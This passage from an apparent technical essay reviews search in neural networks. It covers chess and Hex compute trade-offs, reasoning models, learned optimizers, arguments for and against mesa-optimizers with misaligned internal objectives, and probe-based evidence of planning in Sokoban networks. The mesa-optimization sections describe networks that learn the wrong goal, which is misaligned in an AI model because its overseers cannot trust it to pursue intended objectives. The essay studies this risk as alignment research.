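| Leela: policy alone, then 400 simulations | 2292 | 2858 |

The network learned much of Stockfish's skill, and not by memorizing positions, since almost every new game soon reaches positions outside the training data. Stockfish's expected score against it was still about 91 per cent of the points. The AlphaZero and Leela rows show the effect of search more directly, because each compares the same network with and without search. Search added 693 rating points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela.

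The player built by Ruoss and colleagues runs its network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. They describe it as using no explicit search, but by the definition used here, this is a search one move deep. In games on Lichess, the program also consulted Stockfish when the network rated its top five moves above 99 per cent, because the network couldn't distinguish a quick win from a slow one and sometimes failed to finish a won game without this help.

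Ruoss and colleagues also trained a behavioural-cloning version that does not search. From the position alone, it predicts in one pass the probability that Stockfish would choose each move. The program then plays the most likely move without scoring where any of them leads. In a test with smaller networks and equal amounts of training data, this version was 252 points weaker than the one that scored every move. The gap may be due to the cloning data, which recorded only Stockfish's top choice, rather than to the lack of scoring. They suspected that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close it.

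A fairer test compares a network's policy with its own value output. AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 to 1992 when it scored each legal move with its value output instead of following its policy, and Leela's rose from 2292 to 2418. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gained only 38 points. Its policy alone reached 2347, slightly above Ruoss and colleagues' player, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. A shallow search thus seems to add less when the policy is better.

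### What later chess networks have achieved

Most of the strongest networks that play without tree search learned by imitating it. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that won't search afterwards. The training games also come from a stronger player that does search, so the network meets different positions when it plays alone. They therefore trained a released Leela network further on games it played against itself without tree search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. When they trained it on puzzles alone, it gained more on puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of playing strength.

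Descriptions of how strong these networks are compared with people vary. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls a policy-only Leela network grandmaster-level. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because the evidence comes from fast online games, games between programs and a five-game exhibition. A network's rating can also depend on its opponents. Lichess rated Ruoss and colleagues' player 2895 against people but 2299 against bots. Chess masters who studied its games found that most losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder, the kind of mistake that looking a few moves ahead can catch.

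The top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search (on a different scale from the tournament above). The improved network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) added more than 100 rating points to Leela and helped it beat Stockfish in tournaments, again with search. Better networks have so far made search stronger but not unnecessary, although a policy alone is already enough to beat most human opponents.

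More search brings smaller and smaller gains. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network's rating rose from 1658 with its policy alone to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. A much smaller network distilled from it reached 2873 with 100,000 searches per move. That is 241 points below the original network's rating with 10,000, so the extra search did not make up for what the smaller network had lost.

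### Trading training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. He used Hex, a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved copies at many stages of training. He then tested copies on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. For the same playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the run-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the tree contained a single position and no search remained.

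To see what this means for a designer, suppose that an hour of training produces a network that needs to search 450 positions per move, at a millisecond each. By Jones's ratio, ten hours of training reduce that to 30 positions, and 100 hours reduce it to two. The total computing time then depends on how many moves the system will make:

| Training | Time per move | 10,000 moves | 1 million moves | 100 million moves |
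|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.45 s | 2.3 hours | 126 hours | 12,501 hours |
| 10 hours | 0.03 s | 10.1 hours | 18.3 hours | 843 hours |
| 100 hours | 0.002 s | 100 hours | 101 hours | 156 hours |

All three systems play equally well, but each uses the least total compute for a different number of moves. If run-time compute is proportional to T^−1.18, where T is the training compute, then ten times as much training cuts run-time compute by a factor of about 15. Total compute is then lowest when training takes about 1.18 times as much compute as all the run-time use together, so the two should be roughly equal. For a million moves, that means about ten hours of training.

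Jones was surprised that training compute and run-time compute could be exchanged so easily, because he had expected run-time search to need much less compute than training. His explanation was that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play across the whole range of positions.

The ratio comes from one game with simple rules, on boards small enough for the best networks to play perfectly. Larger problems may be much harder to train for. Each extra row and column multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven, so an 11 × 11 board would need about 50 times as much as a 9 × 9 board if the trend continued. The networks also learned from a tree search of 64 positions per move, so the extra training moved search to an earlier stage rather than eliminating it.

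### Sampling many answers from a language model

The same trade is possible with a language model. The simplest form of run-time search is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a program draws n answers from the model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. If each answer has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 50, that is 92 per cent.

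The program still has to recognize the right answer. Suppose its checker accepts every right answer but also 2 per cent of the wrong ones, and the program picks at random from those it accepts. If p is the chance that a single sample is right, the chance that an accepted answer is right is p/(p + 0.02(1 − p)), or 72 per cent for p = 0.05. More samples cannot raise the success rate above that. On a harder question with p = 0.001, the limit is 5 per cent, because nearly all the accepted answers are wrong. If the checker is a learned reward model, choosing the highest-scoring answer from many samples can also favour answers that the model scores too highly.

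Alternatively, the developer can do the sampling in advance. A program draws 50 answers to each of many training problems, keeps those that pass the check, and trains the model to produce answers like them. If each answer is 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, best-of-50 generates 100,000 tokens per question, while the trained model generates 2,000. The checker is then needed only during training, when the developer can use problems with known answers, but the model's answers to new questions go unchecked.

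Developers can also combine training with search at run time. If training raises p, the chance that a single sample is right, from 0.05 to 0.3 and a reliable checker is still available, ten samples are enough for a 97 per cent chance of a right answer.

### Reasoning models

Another weakness of sampling answers separately is that the model can't use the mistakes in one answer to improve the next. *Reasoning models*, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in late 2024, instead write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to produce the kinds of working that led to correct answers. If a model uses its working to try several approaches, judge them and keep one, rather than to carry out a single long calculation, it is performing a search in which the same network proposes and scores the candidates.

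OpenAI's chart for o1, reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, shows accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rising with either more reinforcement learning or more run-time compute. But the two are not fully interchangeable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that when a model can already solve a task with enough run-time compute, increasing that compute is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. Further training, however, can let the model solve new tasks, largely by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, similarly reports that new models reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expense.

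Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated a counterpart to Jones's ratio. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with 10²⁴ operations needed about 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of about 14. That is close to Jones's 15, possibly by coincidence. The models differ in more than training compute, and the figures count tokens rather than computation. If the better-trained model has three times as many parameters, each token takes about three times as much computation, and the saving falls to a factor of about five.

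The exchange rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of tool use.

Models can also do some of this work without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that models such as GPT-5.5, with no written reasoning, correctly answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

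### Using more compute than in training

Models differ in how much run-time compute they can use well. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay by James Tillman for Forethought (2026), distinguishes models that stop improving at about the largest amount of compute per task they used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving *compute extrapolation*. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had this ability. It took about 0.4 seconds per move in training but could make good use of a minute per move in a match. Tillman estimates that training it to the same level without this ability would have taken 10 to 50 times as much compute.

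Early reasoning models probably lacked compute extrapolation. The essay's clearest evidence comes from *The Markovian Thinker*, which trained a small language model in two ways. In the ordinary version, the model wrote up to 24,000 tokens of continuous working, and its score on a mathematics competition levelled off at about 30 per cent when it was allowed more. In the other version, a program repeatedly deleted all but the last few thousand tokens and had the model continue from there. That model's score was still rising, at about 35 per cent, when its working reached 128,000 tokens.

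Tillman thinks leading companies achieved something similar from about the end of 2025 by having models summarize long working and continue from the summary. He calls the evidence circumstantial because the companies don't publish how much compute each training task used. Ruiloba Portilla's data seem to conflict with Tillman's view, since scores levelled off in every period he examined. But the two may be compatible, because the data also show that the useful amount of working has generally grown, and Tillman expects extrapolation to be easiest where a model can recognize partial progress, as in mathematics and hacking.

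A model may do poorly on a test because its run-time budget was too small. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tests with a fixed run-time budget can underestimate what AI agents can do. If a model keeps improving as the budget grows, testers can conclude from a failure only that it fails within the budget they used.

### What favours search and what favours a policy network

How much search to leave at run time depends first on how accurate the forward model is. A chess program has the exact rules, but a robot's planner often uses a learned model. If a learned model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will get every step right in about 90 per cent of 10-step predictions but only 37 per cent of 100-step predictions. Optimization can make this worse by finding plans that score well only because the model is wrong. Psenka, Rabbat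 and colleagues found in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) that a tiny change to the state fed into a learned model could make it predict that a distant goal was one step away. Their planner therefore does not use the model's gradient with respect to the state. When the model is poor, a policy network trained on real outcomes may do better than a planner.

The work an exhaustive search requires depends on the number of choices at each step and the number of steps it looks ahead. AlphaZero reduces this work with a neural network, whose policy output narrows the search to a few moves and whose value output lets it stop early. For large problems, combining search with a network therefore tends to work better than search alone. Stopping early requires a good way to judge unfinished plans, and distance from the goal is often misleading. In the tasks that Psenka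 and colleagues studied, successful routes often had to move away from the goal first.

Search usually has the advantage in unfamiliar situations, provided that the forward model still holds. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order but move as usual. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network was rated 2054 at ordinary chess but only 1539 at this version. A tree search would still predict the result of every move correctly, though its value network might misjudge the unfamiliar positions. Ruoss and colleagues did not test a tree search for comparison.

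The policy network is faster than search. In their timings, AlphaZero's policy chose a move in 4.5 milliseconds, while 400 simulations took 293 milliseconds. Even scoring each legal move once took 127 milliseconds, because the program evaluated the moves one after another.

Training makes more sense when there are many queries, as in the break-even calculation for amortized networks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the same point about language models. A company with one very valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI models, has more reason to search at run time, because training on many problems of that size would cost far more than searching for the answer to that one.

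## Predicting whether training will produce search inside the network

Training could produce search inside a policy network even though no search program runs around it. Someone who deletes a planner and keeps the network may therefore not have removed all the search. Before examining the network, they can consider how likely its training was to produce search.

### Update rules trained on purpose

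Researchers use "learned optimizer" for two very different things. One is a mesa-optimizer, which may appear without anyone intending it, and the other is an update rule that engineers deliberately train so that it can train other networks.

Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight by a fixed multiple of the loss function's slope. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced this rule with a small *recurrent network*, which has a memory that carries over from one step to the next. If θ stands for the weights of the network in training and f for its loss, the new rule is

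θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(∇f(θ(t)), φ)

Here g is the recurrent network and φ its weights. Each weight in θ gets a separate copy of g, with its own memory but the same φ. To train φ, a program runs the rule on sample problems, adds up the loss at each step, and adjusts φ to lower the sum. The trained rule beat hand-designed ones on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It still beat them when that network had twice as many hidden units, but failed when the units used a different activation function. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the loss rises sharply if the rule runs for many more steps than it was trained for.

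Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to fix this with scale. They used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) to train an update rule on a huge variety of small training problems. The learned rule was faster than a standard rule, Adam with a tuned step size, on all 83 tasks in their benchmark, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. It did poorly on reinforcement learning, which its training didn't include, and when used to continue a finished run. It also requires the number of steps in the run to be specified in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out.

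Later work used far less compute. *Celo* (2025) trained a rule on four tasks, and on 17 unfamiliar tasks it beat other learned rules that had the same training. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a rule in only 4.5 GPU-hours on tiny image-recognition tasks. The rule then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything in its own training, whereas VeLO had failed above 600 million. They attribute this partly to the rule having less to learn, since a person still chooses the step size and the program rescales every update to a standard size.

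These rules, like ordinary gradient descent, take part in a light form of search, but engineers set up that search and chose the loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this *meta-optimization* because the task itself is to optimize. *Mesa-optimization* can arise from any task, such as playing a game, if optimizing internally helps the network do it well.

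### The case for expecting mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" in the narrow sense that Demski discussed, to mean a system that searches internally. They also require the system to represent its objective explicitly. They call a mesa-optimizer's own objective the *mesa-objective*.

Hubinger explained on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, that the definition is based on a network's internals because a network that searches and one that uses a bundle of heuristics (rules of thumb) can behave identically on all the training data. The data therefore can't determine which of them training will produce. The outcome depends on the training method's *inductive biases*, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

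Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks to favour search, and gave a toy model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It takes f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of optimization at run time. Training has to spread the remaining bits over all N situations, but the network can apply its x bits to whichever situation it meets. Each situation therefore gets

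(P − f(x))/N + x bits

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this largest. To see the effect, let P = 400 and f(x) = x²:

| Kinds of situation | Best x | Bits per situation prepared in training | Total bits per situation | Total with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 99 | 101 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

With four kinds of situation, run-time optimization hardly matters. With 400, it does all the work.

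The model's weak point is its assumption that the situations have nothing useful in common. If one heuristic works in thousands of them, training doesn't have to handle each one separately. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network encountered new positions in almost every game and still played well without tree search. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network that good would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally. Researchers can't tell from playing strength whether a network has done so, so they have looked inside chess and Sokoban networks.

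### The compression argument

Their other main argument is that a search program can be shorter than the solutions it replaces. A route through a maze with 10,000 forks takes 10,000 bits to write down, one for each left or right turn. A 250-character path-finding program takes about 2,000 bits, and together with the objective "reach the exit" it replaces the list of turns for that maze and every other. A training process that strongly favoured short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even if it trained on only one maze.

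The argument that training will produce search requires that training favour compact policies and that the most compact policy be a search. The second condition often fails, even if the first holds. The cart's rule, −0.618x, replaces an infinite list of responses and is shorter than any planner. Hubinger and colleagues note that tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so training need not produce a search for it. The argument is strongest for tasks like chess, where one general method covers an enormous number of positions and nobody knows a short rule for the best move.

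Hubinger and colleagues listed several other conditions:

- Gradient descent improves a network by small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.
- A larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches. But a network that is small for its task has more need to compress its policy.
- Memory gives an internal search more time to run.
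- A penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in training.
- A search program around the network may leave less for an internal search to do.
- Predicting people may require a model of how they plan, and the network could reuse that machinery for planning of its own.

They offered these as theoretical considerations and had no experiments to support them.

### Why run-time compute matters

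Vendrov's objection to the compression argument starts from the fact that the shortest program for a task is often very slow. For example, a very short program can sort a deck of cards by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, but a deck has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to give good answers within the network's fixed number of layers and arithmetic operations, and an internal search uses up some of those.

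Suppose a network has 50 layers, and predicting the result of one move takes four layers and 1 per cent of the network's width. It has enough layers to look 12 moves ahead along a single line of play, but only enough width to follow 100 lines at once. With two options at each move, it could compare every line six moves ahead (64 lines) but not seven (128). The six-move search would use much of the network's width across about half its layers. That capacity might be more useful for recognizing patterns that indicate a strong move without search.

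Vendrov also doubts that training favours short descriptions. In a comment on Wentworth's reply to him, he says that the usual methods favour small weights, a different kind of simplicity. If training did favour short descriptions, he would expect developers to be able to compress GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its parameters, but in 2022 he put the practical limit at about half. Another commenter thought that removing half was already a lot, and had preliminary mathematics suggesting that the two kinds of simplicity are closely related. Vendrov agreed that such a result would matter a great deal to his view.

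He allowed for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes, for example, may have few patterns for heuristics to exploit, which would leave few good alternatives to search. Evolution may be another exception, because it has to specify a whole brain through a comparatively small genome. Hubinger and colleagues made the same point about genomes, and noted that deep learning doesn't have this bottleneck because it sets the weights directly.

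The budget is also less fixed than it was in 2022, because a reasoning model can spread a search across the reasoning it writes out. But the objection still applies to what the network computes between one token and the next.

### Searching without listing whole plans

The objection is strongest against a search that scores many complete plans. Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that efficient search rarely does that. It can instead drop some of a problem's constraints and use the solution to the easier problem as a guide. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, and we can use the length of that line to choose which partial paths to extend first. The same method works for many problems, so a network that had learned it wouldn't need to store separate heuristics for each.

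Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with very little free time should start with their calendar whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the shops. Large problems also contain smaller ones of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes a route from Los Angeles to, say, Sacramento, so a procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself to solve the parts. Wentworth argues that one such procedure is more compact than many specialized ones, and that training on varied problems should therefore favour it.

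This largely changed Vendrov's mind. He accepted that general ways of generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect internal algorithms like A*, despite the computation they need. He thought the argument from smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, and the transformers of the time were not recurrent. He still rejected the compression argument.

I think the reply refutes the claim that internal search would be hopelessly wasteful. It doesn't show that training finds such a search. Part of the reply relies on a preference for compactness, which is the premise in dispute. The rest shows only that a good search would be useful if a network had one.

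### Wrong objectives without search

Even if training produces no search, the network may still have learned the wrong goal. Demski's distinction between selection and control applies here too. A *mesa-searcher* compares candidates internally, while a *mesa-controller* steers towards a goal without comparing any.

A network trained to drive the cart to its marker, in a room where a lamp always stands beside the marker, might learn to move by −0.618 times the distance to the lamp. This works until someone moves the lamp, and then the cart drives just as efficiently to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Faced with blue doors and other red objects, it may go to the red objects, and it need not use search to do so.

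*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines mesa-optimizers to include only mesa-searchers, on the assumption that search gives a network a coherent objective. It concedes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Demski thought mesa-controllers might be less worrying because they don't use a model of the world to plan strategically. He was less reassured by a network that had learned how to learn, since it could adapt to new situations without necessarily searching.

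### Agents that learn with frozen weights

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks of this kind on *bandit problems*, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each network's inputs included its last choice and the resulting reward. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the networks new machines. The networks still improved with experience, because their memory held a record of what had paid out. On problems with two independent machines, the best of them did better than two standard algorithms, though not as well as the optimal one. Without the reward as an input, they did no better than chance.

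In another test, one of eleven machines paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1. The last machine's payout identified the one that paid 5, with 0.2 meaning machine 2, 0.3 meaning machine 3, and so on. The player had five turns. Trying the other machines one by one earns about 11 on average. Trying the informative machine first and then staying with the one that pays 5 earns about 20.6, and the trained network did this.

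The network only has to play the last machine, multiply its payout by ten, and play the machine with that number, although the behavior looks like clever planning. It adapts to each new problem without having to compare plans. Any good policy for bandit problems has to use the rewards it observes, so successful training should produce a network that improves with frozen weights, whether or not the network searches.

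A third test was more relevant to planning. The agent chose between two actions, each of which usually led to a different room but sometimes led to the other, and one room was much more likely to contain a reward. Suppose the agent takes the action that usually leads to room B, ends up in room A by chance, and finds a reward there. A simple learner repeats the action that came before the reward. A planner switches to the action that usually leads to A. The network switched, although the algorithm that trained it did no planning. Wang and colleagues caution that there are other interpretations. For instance, a network that remembered which room was good and had a fixed response to each would also switch.

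*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) reported similar results in the same month. Its recurrent network performed almost as well as human-designed algorithms on small, unfamiliar problems, and the method also worked on navigation from images. Both papers show that training can put a learning procedure into a network's weights. But the researchers set up conditions in which such a procedure would help, by training every network on a series of related tasks and including rewards among its inputs.

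### Gradient descent in a transformer's layers

Language models also learn while their weights are frozen. They often do better on a new case when the prompt includes a few examples of the task, which researchers call *in-context learning*. One proposed explanation is that a transformer's layers carry out gradient descent on the examples.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single layer could do this. Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict y for a new input x by fitting a line y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error, with step size η, gives

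w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction is (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An *attention layer* compares the current input with each earlier one and adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match. If the layer uses xᵢx as the match and yᵢ as the information, it computes exactly this sum. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with η = 0.4, the sum for x = 3 is 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which is the correct answer for y = 2x. For the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 2), the same step gives 2.4 instead of 6. More layers can take more steps and get closer to 6.

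They then trained such a layer on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its predictions had the same error as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction, apart from rescalings that make no difference. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for how the inputs were spread out. The setting was highly artificial. The data had no noise, the layer left out a standard operation called softmax, and the network trained only on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

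They call these networks mesa-optimizers, including the one-layer network, which only computes a fixed sum of products. It doesn't calculate the loss or compare two values of w, so it is a closed-form expression by the definitions used here. A network with many layers might carry out a light search of the kind that gradient descent performs, but it would be searching for a line that fits the data in the prompt, not for a plan of action.

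*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) hypothesized that training to predict the next token has the same effect. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that this training leads to one step of gradient descent when the data meet a certain condition, but that in general the trained transformer does not perform plain gradient descent. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers trained on linear regression can match gradient descent or ridge regression, a method with a closed-form solution. Outputs similar to those of gradient descent are therefore weak evidence that a network works step by step.

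Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that the result applies to real language models, which train on ordinary text rather than on long runs of regression examples. The construction would also require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the matrices in Meta's language model LLaMA-7B are much denser. Dense weights can do the same calculation if the network encodes its inputs differently, which weakens this second objection. They also object that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all of them. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time.

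The comparison on LLaMA-7B itself is harder to dismiss. Putting examples in the model's prompt changed its output probabilities differently from training it on the same examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) takes a similar view of the field. It says the evidence is overwhelming that transformers can solve simple supervised tasks by mesa-optimization, but that researchers have hardly investigated more complex tasks.

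### A test of variety and compactness

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the compression argument in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers on sets of related tasks, such as fitting a line to noisy points, and varied the number of different tasks in each set. A transformer could do well by memorizing the tasks and identifying which one it had been given, or by learning a general procedure that also handled new tasks.

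With few training tasks the transformers memorized, and with many they behaved like the general procedure. With an intermediate number, they generalized at first, then shifted to memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Memorizing fits the training tasks better but is more complex, and the gain in fit outweighs the complexity only after enough training. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that task variety helps transformers handle tasks outside the range they trained on and can speed up training.

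These results support the first step of the compression argument, that varied tasks and a preference for simplicity favour compact general procedures. They don't support the second step, because in all three of Wurgaft and colleagues' settings the general procedure had a closed form, such as ridge regression for line fitting, and so didn't need search.

### Features to look for

The table lists what someone can check before examining a network's internals. The evidence is for an effect on internal search specifically, and it is usually weaker than the evidence for an effect on general procedures.

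| Feature of the task or network | Expectation of internal search | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A short rule or formula solves the task | Lower | Fairly strong: trained networks learned such rules for regression, and their behaviour on bandit problems needs nothing more |
| Many varied situations, most of them new | Higher | Moderate for general procedures, from small experiments; weak for search |
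| Many branching choices and few patterns to exploit | Higher | Plausible, and Vendrov accepts it for random mazes |
| Few layers and no written working | Lower | Strong as a limit on long step-by-step searches; weaker as a guide to what training selects |
| Memory, or long written working | Higher | Strong for what a network can compute; moderate for what it learns |
| Training pressure towards short descriptions | Higher, if no short rule exists | Disputed |
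| Training pressure towards fast answers | Lower | Argument only |
| A search program already around the network | Lower | Argument only |
| A search that is useless until nearly complete | Lower | Argument only |
| Training on the behaviour of people who plan | Higher | Argument only |

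## Looking for search inside a trained network

The features of a task and its training only make internal search more or less likely. To find out whether a particular network searches, researchers examine its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute from an input. A plan for the present situation would have to be represented in the activations, because they change with each input while the weights stay fixed.

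### Five kinds of evidence

Five findings, each of which adds to the ones before it, would support the claim that a network searches:

1. Researchers can read its future actions from its present activations.
2. Changing those activations changes what the network does, in the way the reading predicts.
3. The network contains a *transition model*, a forward model that covers a single step.
4. It represents alternative actions or plans and compares them.
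5. Extra computation before it acts improves its plan.

Most of these can also be true of a system that doesn't search. For example, the pursuer that uses a triangle of speeds calculates only one heading. Yet an engineer could read the future meeting point from its memory, redirect the pursuer by editing that point, and find the rule it uses for the target's motion. The routine that approximates P for the cart isn't a search either, although its approximation improves with every pass.

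Search, by definition, requires comparing alternatives, and this is the hardest of the five to establish. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes search from a plan, which it defines as a sequence of future actions. A network could therefore have a plan without having searched for it.

### A network that plays Sokoban

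In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, one bad push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, with no search program around them and no parts modelled on a planning algorithm. Their best design stores its activations in a grid laid out like the level. Three layers update the grid in turn, computing each square's new values mainly from that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move.

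This network solved 99 per cent of new levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. Holding the player still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels helped the network solve about 5 per cent more of them. The delay did not help a simpler recurrent network. Extra computation therefore helps this design, but it might also help a network that uses a complicated set of heuristics instead of search.

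*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses *linear probes* to study a network of the same design. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. In each layer of this network, every square of the board has 32 activations. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies a square's activations by that answer's 32 weights and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total.

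Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never, so each probe had only 160 weights. The researchers took the correct answers from what the player went on to do.

A probe might succeed by computing the answer itself, so its success doesn't prove that the network computed it. To test for this, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the activations. Those probes did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation.

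Together, the answers for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew gradually, often from both ends and for several boxes at once. Sometimes a route that led nowhere was replaced by a longer one that worked, or a box's route changed to a different target. Holding the player still for five steps gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, and over those passes the decoded routes became better predictions of what the player would later do.

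### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the player took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The player walked the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the layer edited. In levels where a box had two routes, the player pushed it along the longer one in 56 to 81 per cent of trials. Adding random weights of similar size worked in at most 34 per cent of trials.

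The researchers had made these simple levels by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on the hardest standard levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing a predicted push changed the player's behaviour to match in 49 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted success in any direction that didn't obviously ruin the level.

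The probe for the player's own movements also predicted well, but editing its predictions changed the player's behaviour only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent under the more generous count. This second test is necessary because a probe can pick up information that is only correlated with the plan, and its accuracy doesn't show that the network acts on that information.

The 2024 study also found that the network had learned to gain time to plan. At the start of some levels, the player walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty. During these circles, the decoded plan improved about 60 per cent faster than at other times. When the researchers held the player still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions in which waiting carried a smaller penalty than moving, and in these, waiting replaced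 many of the circles.

### How the plan grows

Probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network makes it. Several of the same researchers later took up that question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), and found that they could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls *path channels*, a high number on a square means a box or the player will move in a certain direction from there. Of the other 37, some mark the targets or the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

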